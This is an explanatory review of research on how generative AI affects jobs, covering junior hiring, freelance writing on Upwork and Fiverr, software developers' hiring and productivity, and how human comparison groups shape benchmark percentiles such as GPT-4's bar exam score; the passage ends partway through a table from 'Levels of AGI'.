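Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that layoffs because of AI remained uncommon in the New York Fed's annual survey of firms in its region, even though more than 60 per cent of service firms used AI by September 2026, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Some firms had cut back hiring because of AI and others had added people to help them use it, but the most common response was to retrain existing staff. In a separate national survey of small businesses, those that used AI were more likely than others to expect their workforce to grow.

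These answers suggest that most firms do not see AI as a reason to employ fewer people. But surveys usually count firms rather than jobs. If 95 firms each retrain a few people and 5 large firms each cancel 200 graduate posts, only 5 per cent of firms have reduced hiring, but they have cut 1,000 posts.

Managers also have reasons to give misleading answers. Some blame AI for cuts that have other causes, because a firm that seems to be modernising looks better to investors than one that made a mistake. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing". Others may not mention AI because they fear upsetting staff or customers. Some managers may not know whether AI played a part. A manager who loses the budget for hiring graduates may be told only that the company is saving money, and may not think of AI as the cause even if better software made the cut easier to manage.

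### Evidence that could separate the causes

The explanations imply different hiring patterns. If high interest rates are the main cause, junior hiring in exposed jobs should recover as rates fall, but the ADP records showed no such recovery by June 2026. If remote work is the main cause, juniors should regain ground at firms that bring staff back to the office. If the problem is lost schooling, later graduates, who were younger when schools closed and had more time to catch up, should do better than earlier ones.

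If AI is the main cause, junior employment should keep lagging in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, including jobs done on site. Payroll records already show slower employment growth for young workers in occupations with more automated use of Claude, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education and remote work do not predict this pattern. This is probably their best evidence that AI is the cause, but the occupations they compare may differ in other ways.

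Better evidence would connect a firm's actual use of AI to its later decisions about junior posts. Meng and Chen call for records of whom firms recruit, whether they replace people who leave, and how much AI they used before each decision. Even with such records, firms that choose AI may differ from those that do not, which is one reason existing studies of adopters conflict. A large employer could avoid this problem by giving AI to some offices by lottery and letting every office decide how many graduates to hire over the next few years. Researchers would also need the hiring plans from before the lottery. If head office had already cut graduate posts everywhere in expectation of AI, the offices with and without it would look the same.

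## What has happened to cheap and expensive freelance work, especially writing

Payroll records leave out freelancers, who sell their work one job at a time. On freelance platforms, low-end work usually means low-priced work, such as a $15 product description rather than a $5,000 company report. If AI is replacing cheap skilled work, the loss should appear early on these platforms, because clients can stop buying at once.

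If a marketing assistant at an online shop spends a third of their time writing product descriptions, the shop can't cut just that part of the job. It still needs someone to answer emails, attend meetings and deal with suppliers, and dismissing the assistant may involve a notice period or severance pay. A shop that buys its descriptions from a freelancer can just stop ordering them. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, freelance tasks such as writing a blog post or designing a logo are also easy to hand to a chatbot because they are well defined and require little knowledge of the client's firm.

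Freelancers are a poor guide to what happens to employees, because someone who sells work that a stranger can do from a short brief is in an unusually weak position against AI. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by three economists who studied freelancers, cautions that their results may not carry over to traditional employment.

### Writers on Upwork after ChatGPT's release

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) studied Upwork, a large online marketplace where clients post short, mostly remote jobs and freelancers bid for them. In April 2023 they collected the public work histories of about 92,500 freelancers who each worked in a single occupation. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT was less likely to affect.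 The data run from January 2022 to April 2023, so they cover only the first five months after ChatGPT's release.

| Outcome for writers and editors, relative to other freelancers | Change after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| Jobs started per month | −2.0% |
| Monthly earnings on Upwork | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting any job in a given month | −1.2 percentage points |
| Jobs per month, among those who had any | −4.7% |
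| Monthly earnings, among those who had any | −5.1% (not statistically significant) |

The two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards the gap between them widened month by month, as one would expect if more clients were learning to use it. Among freelancers who still had work, jobs and earnings fell by similar percentages, so in those first months writers seem mostly to have lost orders, with little sign yet of lower pay per job.

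The 5.2 per cent is a rough figure, and the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size. In an average month about 82 per cent of the freelancers started no job, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Hui and colleagues therefore used a substitute for the logarithm that accepts zeros, but its results depend partly on the unit of measurement. Measuring the same earnings in cents instead of dollars would give a different percentage.

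The data also omit anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, so the study understates the damage if ChatGPT drove some writers off Upwork. It would overstate the damage if writers replaced the lost jobs with work elsewhere, but the study cites earlier research in which few freelancers used several platforms at once.

As a check, they repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released in 2022, and again found that jobs and earnings fell. A similar result at a different time and in a different trade makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022, a month after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, and clients who were short of money may have cut their design budgets first.

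### Whether the best freelancers lost the most

The most surprising claim from this research is that successful freelancers lost more than others. For every 1 per cent increase in a freelancer's past earnings, job opportunities fell by a further 0.5 per cent and monthly income by a further 1.7 per cent, according to *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the association that published the study.

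Those numbers can't be right as worded. A writer who had earned 10 per cent more than a colleague would lose roughly 17 per cent more income, and one who had earned twice as much would lose everything, yet the average loss was only about 5 per cent. The figures probably refer to a one-unit increase in the logarithm of past earnings, which means earnings about 2.7 times as high. On that reading, a writer who had earned twice as much as a colleague lost only a further 1.2 per cent of income.

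The 2023 version of the study also makes a simpler comparison, between writers with past earnings below and above the median. After ChatGPT's release, the lower earners started 2.0 per cent fewer jobs and the higher earners 3.2 per cent fewer. Income fell 2.9 per cent more among the higher earners, but that difference was not statistically significant. The economists tried five other measures of quality, including clients' ratings of past work and the freelancer's hourly rate. On all six measures, the estimated loss of jobs was larger among the stronger freelancers, but only two of the differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. The evidence is much stronger for image work, where the higher earners lost a further 7 per cent of jobs and 14 per cent of income.

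The study gives good evidence that a strong record on Upwork did not protect writers, but only weak evidence that it made things worse for them. Part of the difference could be an artefact, because the data include months without work. Suppose demand falls by a tenth. A freelancer who used to find work in ten months of the year loses one of those months, while someone who used to find work in one month loses a tenth of a month on average. The busier freelancer can therefore show the larger drop even when both lose the same share of their orders.

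The economists' own explanation, published by Brookings, is that skill compression gives clients less reason to pay extra for an excellent copy-editor. But a client who pastes a draft into ChatGPT and hires nobody takes work from excellent and mediocre copy-editors alike, and the Upwork data don't show whether clients chose cheaper copy-editors or hired none. The overall fall in writing jobs suggests that at least some clients stopped hiring people.

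We can't learn much about top professionals from either explanation, because a freelancer in the upper half of Upwork's earnings is not necessarily among the best few per cent of writers. The average freelancer in the sample started a job about once every three months, earned $171 a month on the platform and asked for $28 an hour. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Upwork's highly skilled workers would count as highly skilled in the wider population. A leading seller may also have earned a lot by selling standardised work in bulk, like the veteran copywriter with the $15 product descriptions, in which case high past earnings would identify the person whose orders are easiest to replace.

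The study measured how clients reacted to a new and rather unreliable chatbot. AI has improved a lot since then, so the losses could have spread to more expensive writing. Clients have also had time to find out where they still need a writer.

### Experience helps in some kinds of work

Later research on freelancers found a similar pattern for writing as a whole. Wang and colleagues list four studies that found lower demand or earnings in easily automated freelance tasks such as writing and translation. One of these, by Demirci and colleagues and summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that advertisements for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual work. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17 per cent.

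Another of the four, by Teutloff and colleagues, separates novices from skilled freelancers. They sorted jobs by whether AI could substitute for the work or complement it. Demand for substitutable work such as writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, puts that fall at 20 to 50 per cent. In complementary work, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

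These findings are compatible with the Upwork study. Even the successful writers there sold text that clients could get from ChatGPT. Skilled machine-learning programmers sold something that clients wanted more of because of ChatGPT, such as a chatbot connected to the client's own records. A veteran translator could therefore lose work while a veteran programmer on the same platform gained it. The view that AI hurts juniors and strengthens seniors fits the jobs that ChatGPT complements, but in writing, everyone who sells that kind of text seems to lose.

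Skilled programmers may have gained partly because of a boom in building AI products, which would have raised demand for them even if AI didn't make them more productive. Novice programmers may also have faced more competition from people moving from fields where demand was shrinking. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites evidence that freelancers changed how they positioned themselves after generative AI arrived, and that some left their platform when demand fell.

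### What firms spent on freelancers and on AI

Job counts don't show whether the clients who left were using AI instead. Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, used the company's payment records, which show what firms spent on both freelancers and AI. Ramp sells software that helps firms control costs, so it benefits from a finding that AI saves money.

The study covers firms that paid a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of their total spending that went to these marketplaces fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. Moretti (2026), in *What the jobs report won't show*, reports from Ramp's later figures that by the first quarter of 2026 the marketplaces' share had fallen to 0.10 per cent and the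 AI companies' share had risen to 5.98 per cent. Of the firms that used freelancers in 2022, 58.5 per cent had stopped.

Some of that decline would have happened without AI. Any group of customers chosen because they were buying something in early 2022 will include fewer buyers four years later, and the study leaves out firms that started using freelancers after mid-2022. The marketplaces' share can also fall because a firm spends more on other things. Spending on marketplaces began to shrink from quarter to quarter only around the third quarter of 2024, so growth in other spending probably explains part of the earlier fall in share.

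Most of these firms' AI spending cannot have replaced spending on freelancers either, because AI now accounts for 5.98 per cent of their spending, about nine times the share that freelance marketplaces received in 2021.

To better isolate cause and effect, Stevens compared firms that relied heavily on marketplaces before ChatGPT with firms that used them lightly. The heavy users later cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than light users did. They also adopted AI earlier and spent a larger share on it. Their AI spending rose by about 3 cents for each dollar they withdrew from marketplaces.

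The comparison has a weakness, because Stevens sorted firms by their marketplace spending in the second quarter of 2022 and then measured the change from early 2022. A firm in the middle of a big freelance project that spring would count as a heavy user, then spend less when the project ended. The heavy users' marketplace spending may already have been falling, since it was significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022. Their faster move to AI is harder to explain by the timing of projects.

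The 3-cent figure is also uncertain. It was 30 cents in the next most exposed group of firms, and Stevens thinks the true figure is most likely between the two. Elsewhere, the paper describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, which would mean 4 or 5 cents per dollar.

These figures leave out part of the cost of getting AI to do a freelancer's work. The study does not count employees' time, or spending on AI from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which Ramp's records don't separate from spending on those companies' other products. For example, a firm that stopped buying $10,000 worth of articles a year and spent $300 more on AI would appear to save 97 per cent. If an employee who costs $50 an hour then spent 60 hours a year prompting the model and correcting its drafts, that would add $3,000 and reduce the saving to 67 per cent. AI spending per dollar withdrawn from freelancers would also look low if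 some of the firms just stopped publishing articles, because nothing would have replaced the freelancer.

### Fiverr's and Upwork's results in 2026

Fiverr, where many sellers offer small jobs at fixed prices, reports the number of buyers separately from what each one spends. The first two rows of this table come from Fiverr's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and each covers the previous twelve months. The third row is the product of the first two.

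| | To June 2025 | To June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active buyers | 3.425 million | 2.676 million | −21.9% |
| Average spending per buyer | $318 | $368 | +16% |
| Total spending | $1,089 million | $985 million | −10% |

Fiverr presents the rise in spending per buyer as progress towards more valuable work, but an average can also rise because people who spend little have left. Fiverr lost 749,000 buyers and about $104 million of spending, or $139 per lost buyer. If the buyers who left had each been spending $139 a year and everyone else's spending had stayed the same, the average would have risen from $318 to $368.

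However, the number of clients who completed projects worth at least $1,000 did rise, by 13 per cent. That growth is too small to offset the decline in cheaper work, because such projects make up only 15 per cent of the value of completed orders. Even if they grew by 20 per cent, a fall of less than 4 per cent in the rest would cancel the gain. Fiverr itself says that cheap work is shrinking faster than expensive work is growing.

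The decline got steeper in the third quarter. Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that Fiverr's active buyers fell 25.8 per cent from a year earlier, to 2.4 million, while average spending per buyer rose 12.9 per cent, to $373. These figures imply that total spending over twelve months fell about 16 per cent. Marketplace revenue for the quarter fell 24.7 per cent. Projects of $1,000 or more reached 16 per cent of order value, but growth in the strongest categories had slowed.

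Those categories were programming and graphic design, not writing. According to CTech (2026), the second-quarter decline came mainly from basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming. So in design and programming, cheap work shrank while expensive work grew. Fiverr has reported no similar growth in expensive writing, which might also be shrinking or might just be too small a part of Fiverr's business to mention.

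A $1,000 project may not be the work of a top professional, since it could consist of 50 simple product pages at $20 each. Larger orders of such pages would make the work on Fiverr look more valuable even though it was no harder.

Fiverr attributes most of the loss of buyers to the decline in cheap work, but it also blames changes in online search. People increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of clicking through search results, so fewer of them reach Fiverr's website. This effect of AI differs from substitution, because someone who never sees Fiverr may either use AI to write the text or hire a copywriter elsewhere. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, says the company's problem is attracting customers, not its freelancers' talent. The company has an interest in that explanation, since it can rebuild its marketing more easily than it can bring back demand for work that AI does almost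 for free.

The average Upwork client spends almost 15 times as much a year as the average Fiverr client. In its remarks on the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported total client spending of $914 million and a record $5,418 in yearly spending per active client, up 8 per cent. Spending per contract rose by 9 per cent, and the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7 per cent. Both averages could also rise because small clients leave. StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that automation of simpler work and changes in Google Search both reduced the number of active clients in the previous quarter. The growth in the number of very large contracts is better evidence of demand for expensive work, because the departure of small clients cannot cause it.

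Clients also spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, about $40 million (55 per cent) more than a year earlier. This fits the finding that demand has grown for people who can build and run AI systems. But Upwork describes the figure as spending on freelancers who have AI skills. If it covers all their work, it could include jobs that clients would have bought anyway from someone who has since added AI to their profile.

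### When the time saved lowers the price

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who sell their work on online platforms. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, but they usually assumed that it would replace other people. The paper expresses doubt that this will hold for long, because clients use the same tools and can offer less for work that now takes less time. Freelancers can therefore lose income even if they keep all their orders.

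A freelancer who charges $60 for an article that takes six hours earns $10 an hour. If AI cuts the time to two hours, the freelancer earns $30 an hour as long as clients don't know this. Once clients have tried the tool themselves, they may offer only $20 for the article. The freelancer is then back to $10 an hour and has to sell three times as many articles to earn the same income. If clients buy only twice as many, the freelancer's income falls by a third.

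In that case, only data on what clients pay would reveal the freelancer's loss. Article counts would show a boom, and productivity measurements would show that AI had made the freelancer three times as fast. The interviews with 30 people can't show how common such losses are. The Upwork study had data on what clients paid, but it ended before most clients had much experience with ChatGPT.

Experienced writers can avoid this price cut only if clients can't easily judge how long the work takes or are paying for something other than time. A company that hires a well-known speechwriter for an important announcement is also paying for discretion and for someone to hold responsible if the speech goes badly. Both matter less on freelance platforms, where clients compare dozens of offers for the same brief.

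### Translators, journalists and novelists

Translators faced competition from capable machines before other writers did. Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and colleagues, which found that the introduction of Google's machine translation reduced translators' employment, especially in tasks with analytical elements. This result suggests that AI does not always begin by replacing the work that people find easiest.

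Cheaper translation also increased the amount of translated text. Brookings describes a study of eBay, where machine translation significantly increased trade between countries. Few sellers of second-hand goods would have paid someone to translate their listings into Spanish, so most of this text probably took no work from translators, but it created little work for them either.

The effects may be smaller or slower for writers with permanent jobs. The Danish survey, which included journalists, found no change in chatbot users' pay or hours up to the end of 2024. Newspapers also employ reporters to make phone calls, maintain contacts and visit courts, and a chatbot that speeds up the writing doesn't do most of that work. A freelance journalist who rewrites press releases for a fixed fee is in a position closer to that of the copywriters on Upwork.

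Novelists are less exposed than freelancers because they mostly earn advances and royalties rather than competing for commissions on price. AI could still reduce their income by filling online bookshops with cheap novels that compete for readers, particularly in genres where readers buy many similar books. Well-known authors would probably lose income last, because their readers look for them by name. Many novelists also pay their bills with copywriting, editing or translation, so they could lose the income that supports their fiction before they lose any readers to AI.

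## Which software developers AI replaces and which it helps

Programmers adopted generative AI early, and they store code on sites such as GitHub, which log who changed what and when. Researchers can therefore measure developers' output as well as their employment. This makes software an especially good field for studying whether AI replaces junior people as such or a kind of work that juniors do more of.

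### Young developers' jobs and pay

In the ADP payroll records, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025, according to slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented in January 2026. There was no comparable fall among older developers.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the gap later shrank. They found no such pattern for young workers in AI-exposed occupations generally. Firms may have mainly stopped hiring their lower-paid beginners. If a firm with four juniors on $80,000 and four on $120,000 loses two from the first group and doesn't replace them, average junior pay rises from $100,000 to about $107,000 without anyone getting a raise. Or fewer young people may have been looking for these jobs, which would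 raise pay and reduce employment even if firms wanted as many juniors as before.

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, studied American occupations that involve a lot of programming, which make up about 3.7 per cent of the workforce. Employment in these occupations is still growing, but the growth rate has nearly halved since ChatGPT's release, as The Decoder reports. Crane and Soto found that slower growth in the industries that employ programmers does not explain the change, so something seems to have affected programmers in particular. Possible causes include AI and the 2022 tax change mentioned earlier, which also affected programmers in every industry.

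TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper and better software can raise demand enough to create more jobs for developers, though beginners may not get them.

### Hiring at firms that bought Copilot

The job-advertisement studies described earlier have conflicting results on whether junior openings fell more than senior ones, and they cover AI-exposed occupations as a whole. The best evidence on software comes from actual hires.

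Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,425 large firms that used GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing code that does not contain AI. GitHub launched a business version of its AI assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Its salespeople had a natural opportunity to offer Copilot when a customer's contract came up for review, and the firms had agreed to those review dates before the launch. Some firms therefore got Copilot earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

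Firms that adopted Copilot went on to employ about 1.8 per cent more software engineers, but their engineering teams had already been growing, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. This may partly explain why the studies of AI adopters described earlier conflict.

Using the review dates instead, Raymond and Dillon found that a review raised the chance of having Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points and lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087, or about 8 per cent. If the whole fall came from the roughly one firm in five that adopted because of the review, the effect at those firms was

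−0.087 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.45,

which corresponds to 36 per cent fewer hires. The 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 65 per cent, so the direction is much better established than the size. Departures did not change detectably. Neither did the hiring of accountants or financial analysts, whose work is exposed to AI but not to Copilot.

Hiring of software engineers fell by about 35 per cent. Hiring of junior engineers fell by about 45 per cent, apparently relative to senior hiring, with an interval from 1 to 85 per cent. But Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change for people who build and run computer systems and networks, including junior staff. The people these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere, so the figures do not measure how many developers lost out overall.

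### Why productivity studies disagree

If AI made juniors much more productive, firms might want more of them. In field experiments that gave developers access to Copilot at random, Cui and colleagues found signs that it helped less experienced developers more. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported two trials with experienced developers, who were slower with AI in the first and possibly faster in the second. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) analysed public code on GitHub, and its final version, published in January 2026, found gains only among experienced developers.

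| Study | Developers | Tools | Outcome | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 employees of three large companies | Early Copilot, from 2022 | Tasks completed | +26% |
| METR, first trial | 16 experienced open-source developers, 246 tasks | Tools such as Cursor Pro, February–June 2025 | Time per task | +19% |
| METR, second trial | 57 experienced open-source developers, over 800 tasks | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, from August 2025 | Time per task | −18% for returning developers, −4% for new ones |
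| Daniotti and colleagues | 160,097 open-source developers | Any AI that writes Python code, up to 2024 | Saved code changes per quarter | +3.6% |

The results conflict partly because the studies had different kinds of participants. Cui and colleagues studied employees with a range of experience, while METR recruited developers who knew their own projects very well. Such developers may take longer to explain a change to an AI tool than to make it themselves. METR's trial therefore shows little about beginners, but it shows that developers can misjudge their tools, because the participants believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

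Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise Python functions written by AI, then compared each developer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. In the 2025 version of the study, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41 per cent of their code and the most experienced developers for 28 per cent. But early-career developers showed no significant gain in output, while experienced developers produced more and moved more readily into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

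These results don't necessarily contradict the larger gains for juniors in the Copilot experiments. An employee who finishes a task early usually gets another one, but a student who finishes a hobby project in half the time may just stop, so the number of saved changes would not show the benefit. People may also use more AI in months when they have more programming to do, which would make AI look more useful than it is. The Copilot experiments avoid that problem because access was assigned at random, so they are better evidence of cause and effect, but only for the tools of that time.

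METR's finding that AI slows experts down is out of date now that there are newer tools. The ten developers who returned for the second trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers this result unreliable too and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

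A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A developer has eight small tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 10 per cent. Two larger tasks take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten tasks from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 per cent. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10 per cent.

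The second trial also started before the models of November 2025, which the programmer Willison (2026) described as an inflection point that let AI tackle much harder coding problems. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024, so they miss coding agents almost entirely. The 26 per cent gain from early Copilot is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Whether less experienced developers still gain more is a separate question, because using an agent well takes different skills from accepting a suggested line.

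### From suggested lines to finished tasks

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared three generations of AI coding tools using records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone on a task and return a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone has to review before it becomes part of the program.

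| | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who specifies the task | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who divides it into steps | Developer | Developer and agent | Agent |
| Who writes the code | Developer, with suggestions | Agent | Agent |
| Who checks it | Developer, line by line | Agent runs tests, developer supervises | Agent runs tests, developer reviews the result |
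| Increase in saved code changes, including earlier tools | 40% | 140% | 180% |

With autocomplete, a beginner could contribute by turning a senior developer's plan into code. An autonomous agent can now do that, so people are left mainly to decide what to build and judge the result. A beginner can learn to do both, but a firm that already has someone who does them well may prefer to give that person the agent.

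Developers who used all three generations of tools saved 2.8 times as many changes as before, but they published only 30 per cent more new versions of their software. The extra code has to pass through stages that still depend on people. Demirer and colleagues describe the usable output from an agent at each stage as

usable output = the smaller of (AI output) and (φ × hours of human review),

where φ is the amount of AI output that a person can review in an hour. If a reviewer can check three changes an hour and has four hours, the firm gets at most 12 usable changes, whether the agent produces 12 or 1,200.

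They also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what arrives from the previous stage and human effort at the next one, which means that more code is a poor replacement for people's time. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the next stage's output by no more than

(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1)),

if human effort there stays fixed. Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when the supply of code grows by 1 per cent. If θ is one half, the limit is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Infinite code would then raise output by just 26 per cent.

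This is the strongest argument that AI helps experienced developers, because a firm with far more code to review should value good reviewers more. The argument depends on review staying slow. If agents made fewer mistakes or reliably checked one another's work, φ would rise and each reviewer could approve much more code.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that demand for software will grow fast enough to absorb the extra output. The number of new apps rose on three of four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. However, the marketplaces don't include software that firms write for their own use, and unmet demand for that software may be greater.

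The results come from observing developers who chose to adopt these tools. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, but someone may still adopt an agent just as they start a large project. The gains were larger among less active developers, who aren't necessarily less experienced, since a veteran may rarely contribute to public projects.

### Success rates by task at OpenAI

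Agents have improved a great deal since those trials, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, but in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

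How useful such rates are depends on how long it takes to check the work. For example, a team might hand AI 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, then need someone to check every result and redo the failures from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Hours without AI | Hours with AI, 20-minute checks | Hours with AI, one-hour checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 300 | 96 | 163 |
| 46% | 300 | 195 | 262 |
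| 25% | 300 | 258 | 325 |

If each check takes an hour, the agent that succeeds a quarter of the time uses up more of the team's hours than it saves. If checks take 20 minutes, the same agent saves time overall. In practice, failed attempts are often partly usable, which would improve all these figures, but an error that slips through could lose the team far more than three hours.

AI agents still tend to need human help with longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did.

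OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they keep the work they expect agents to fail at, the success rates overstate what agents could do across the whole job. Few software firms have staff as skilled at directing agents, or can spend as much on agents.

### Seniority or the kind of work

Four invented tasks help separate the two explanations.

| | Easy to specify and check | Hard to specify or check |
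|---|---|---|
| Usually junior work | Make a form accept dates in a new format | Find out why a few customers' orders occasionally vanish |
| Usually senior work | Make a calculation run twice as fast with identical results | Decide whether to rebuild an ageing payment system |

If seniority determines what AI replaces, AI should replace the tasks in the top row first. If specification and checking matter more, it should first replace those in the left-hand column, including the senior specialist's calculation.

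In the hiring data, the kind of work seems to matter more than seniority, though the evidence is not decisive. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate how much of each role consists of writing, testing and documenting code. In the year after a contract review, hiring fell by about 4 per cent more in roles that were one standard deviation more coding-intensive, roughly the difference between a software tester and an application developer. After they allowed for this, being junior was associated with a further fall of only 1.2 per cent, but the standard error was 4 points, so a junior effect of several per cent remains possible. Junior hiring also fell further behind senior hiring where the work involved more coding.

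Coding intensity is an imperfect measure of how easily someone can check the work. Developers can test code, but tests catch only the problems that somebody thought of. OpenAI's results raise a similar difficulty. Monitoring a training run involves watching for known warning signs, which a team could assign to a junior. Writing code that serves models is specialist work, but people can measure the code's speed and compare its output with a known answer. If only ease of checking mattered, agents should do better at this work than they do. Difficulty and knowledge of the surrounding system probably matter too, and both tend to go with seniority.

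Experience therefore seems to protect developers mainly by getting them tasks that AI is less able to take over. A developer with twenty years' experience who mostly carries out precise written requests is in much the same position as the veteran copywriter with the $15 product descriptions. A graduate whose job is tracing vanished orders is safer for now, though firms may not hire graduates for that work.

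## How the choice of human comparison changes what a test of AI shows

Whether AI writes or programs "better than humans" depends on which humans it is measured against. Researchers have compared AI with members of the public, exam candidates, freelancers, experienced professionals and prize-winning novelists.

### Applicants and practitioners

Suppose 1,000 people sit a licensing exam and the best 300 get a licence. An AI system that outscores 750 of the applicants is at the 75th percentile of that group. But those 750 include all 700 who failed, so the system outscores only 50 of the 300 who can practise, and none of the best ten. That puts it at about the 17th percentile of practitioners.

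More generally, if a share f of applicants fail and the system outscores a share p of all applicants, with p larger than f, its percentile among those who passed is

(p − f) / (1 − f).

Here that is (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.30, or about 0.17. The table shows what happens as the system improves.

| Applicants beaten (of 1,000) | Practitioners beaten (of 300) | Percentile of practitioners | Beaten among the best ten |
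|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | 50 | 17th | 0 |
| 850 | 150 | 50th | 0 |
| 950 | 250 | 83rd | 0 |
| 991 | 291 | 97th | 1 |

When the system rises from the 75th to the 95th percentile of applicants, it moves from near the bottom of the profession to well above the typical practitioner. A comparison with only the ten best practitioners would show no progress over the same period.

The example assumes that the exam measures what practitioners do and that practitioners would still get the scores they got as applicants. Neither is very likely for people who have been in practice for twenty years.

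### GPT-4's bar exam score

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. It said the score of 298 out of 400 was in the top 10 per cent of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for that percentile. The score is close to the 90th percentile on a chart from a February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

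Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The formula for practitioners gives the same answer for the whole exam. About 31 per cent of first-timers score below the most common pass mark, so the calculation is (0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 = 0.45, or the 45th percentile. Martínez's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 300 in the paper's own conversion table.

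With the same answers, GPT-4 ranked in the top tenth of one group and slightly below the middle of another. On the essays, which resemble legal work more than multiple-choice questions do, it beat only about one in seven of the people who passed. But that essay score is doubtful, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no reported training as bar examiners and compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland rather than using the official marking guide.

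The instructions given to the AI also mattered. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with almost no instructions, it got 70.9 per cent right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5 per cent. Among people who passed the exam, those scores rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this part.

The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* OpenAI had also said "test-takers", not "lawyers", so anyone who concluded that GPT-4 beat nine out of ten lawyers had changed the comparison group. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its result is weak evidence of what current models would score.

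### Percentiles in "Levels of AGI"

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind used human percentiles to define stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their scale has five levels of performance above "No AI".

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
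| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
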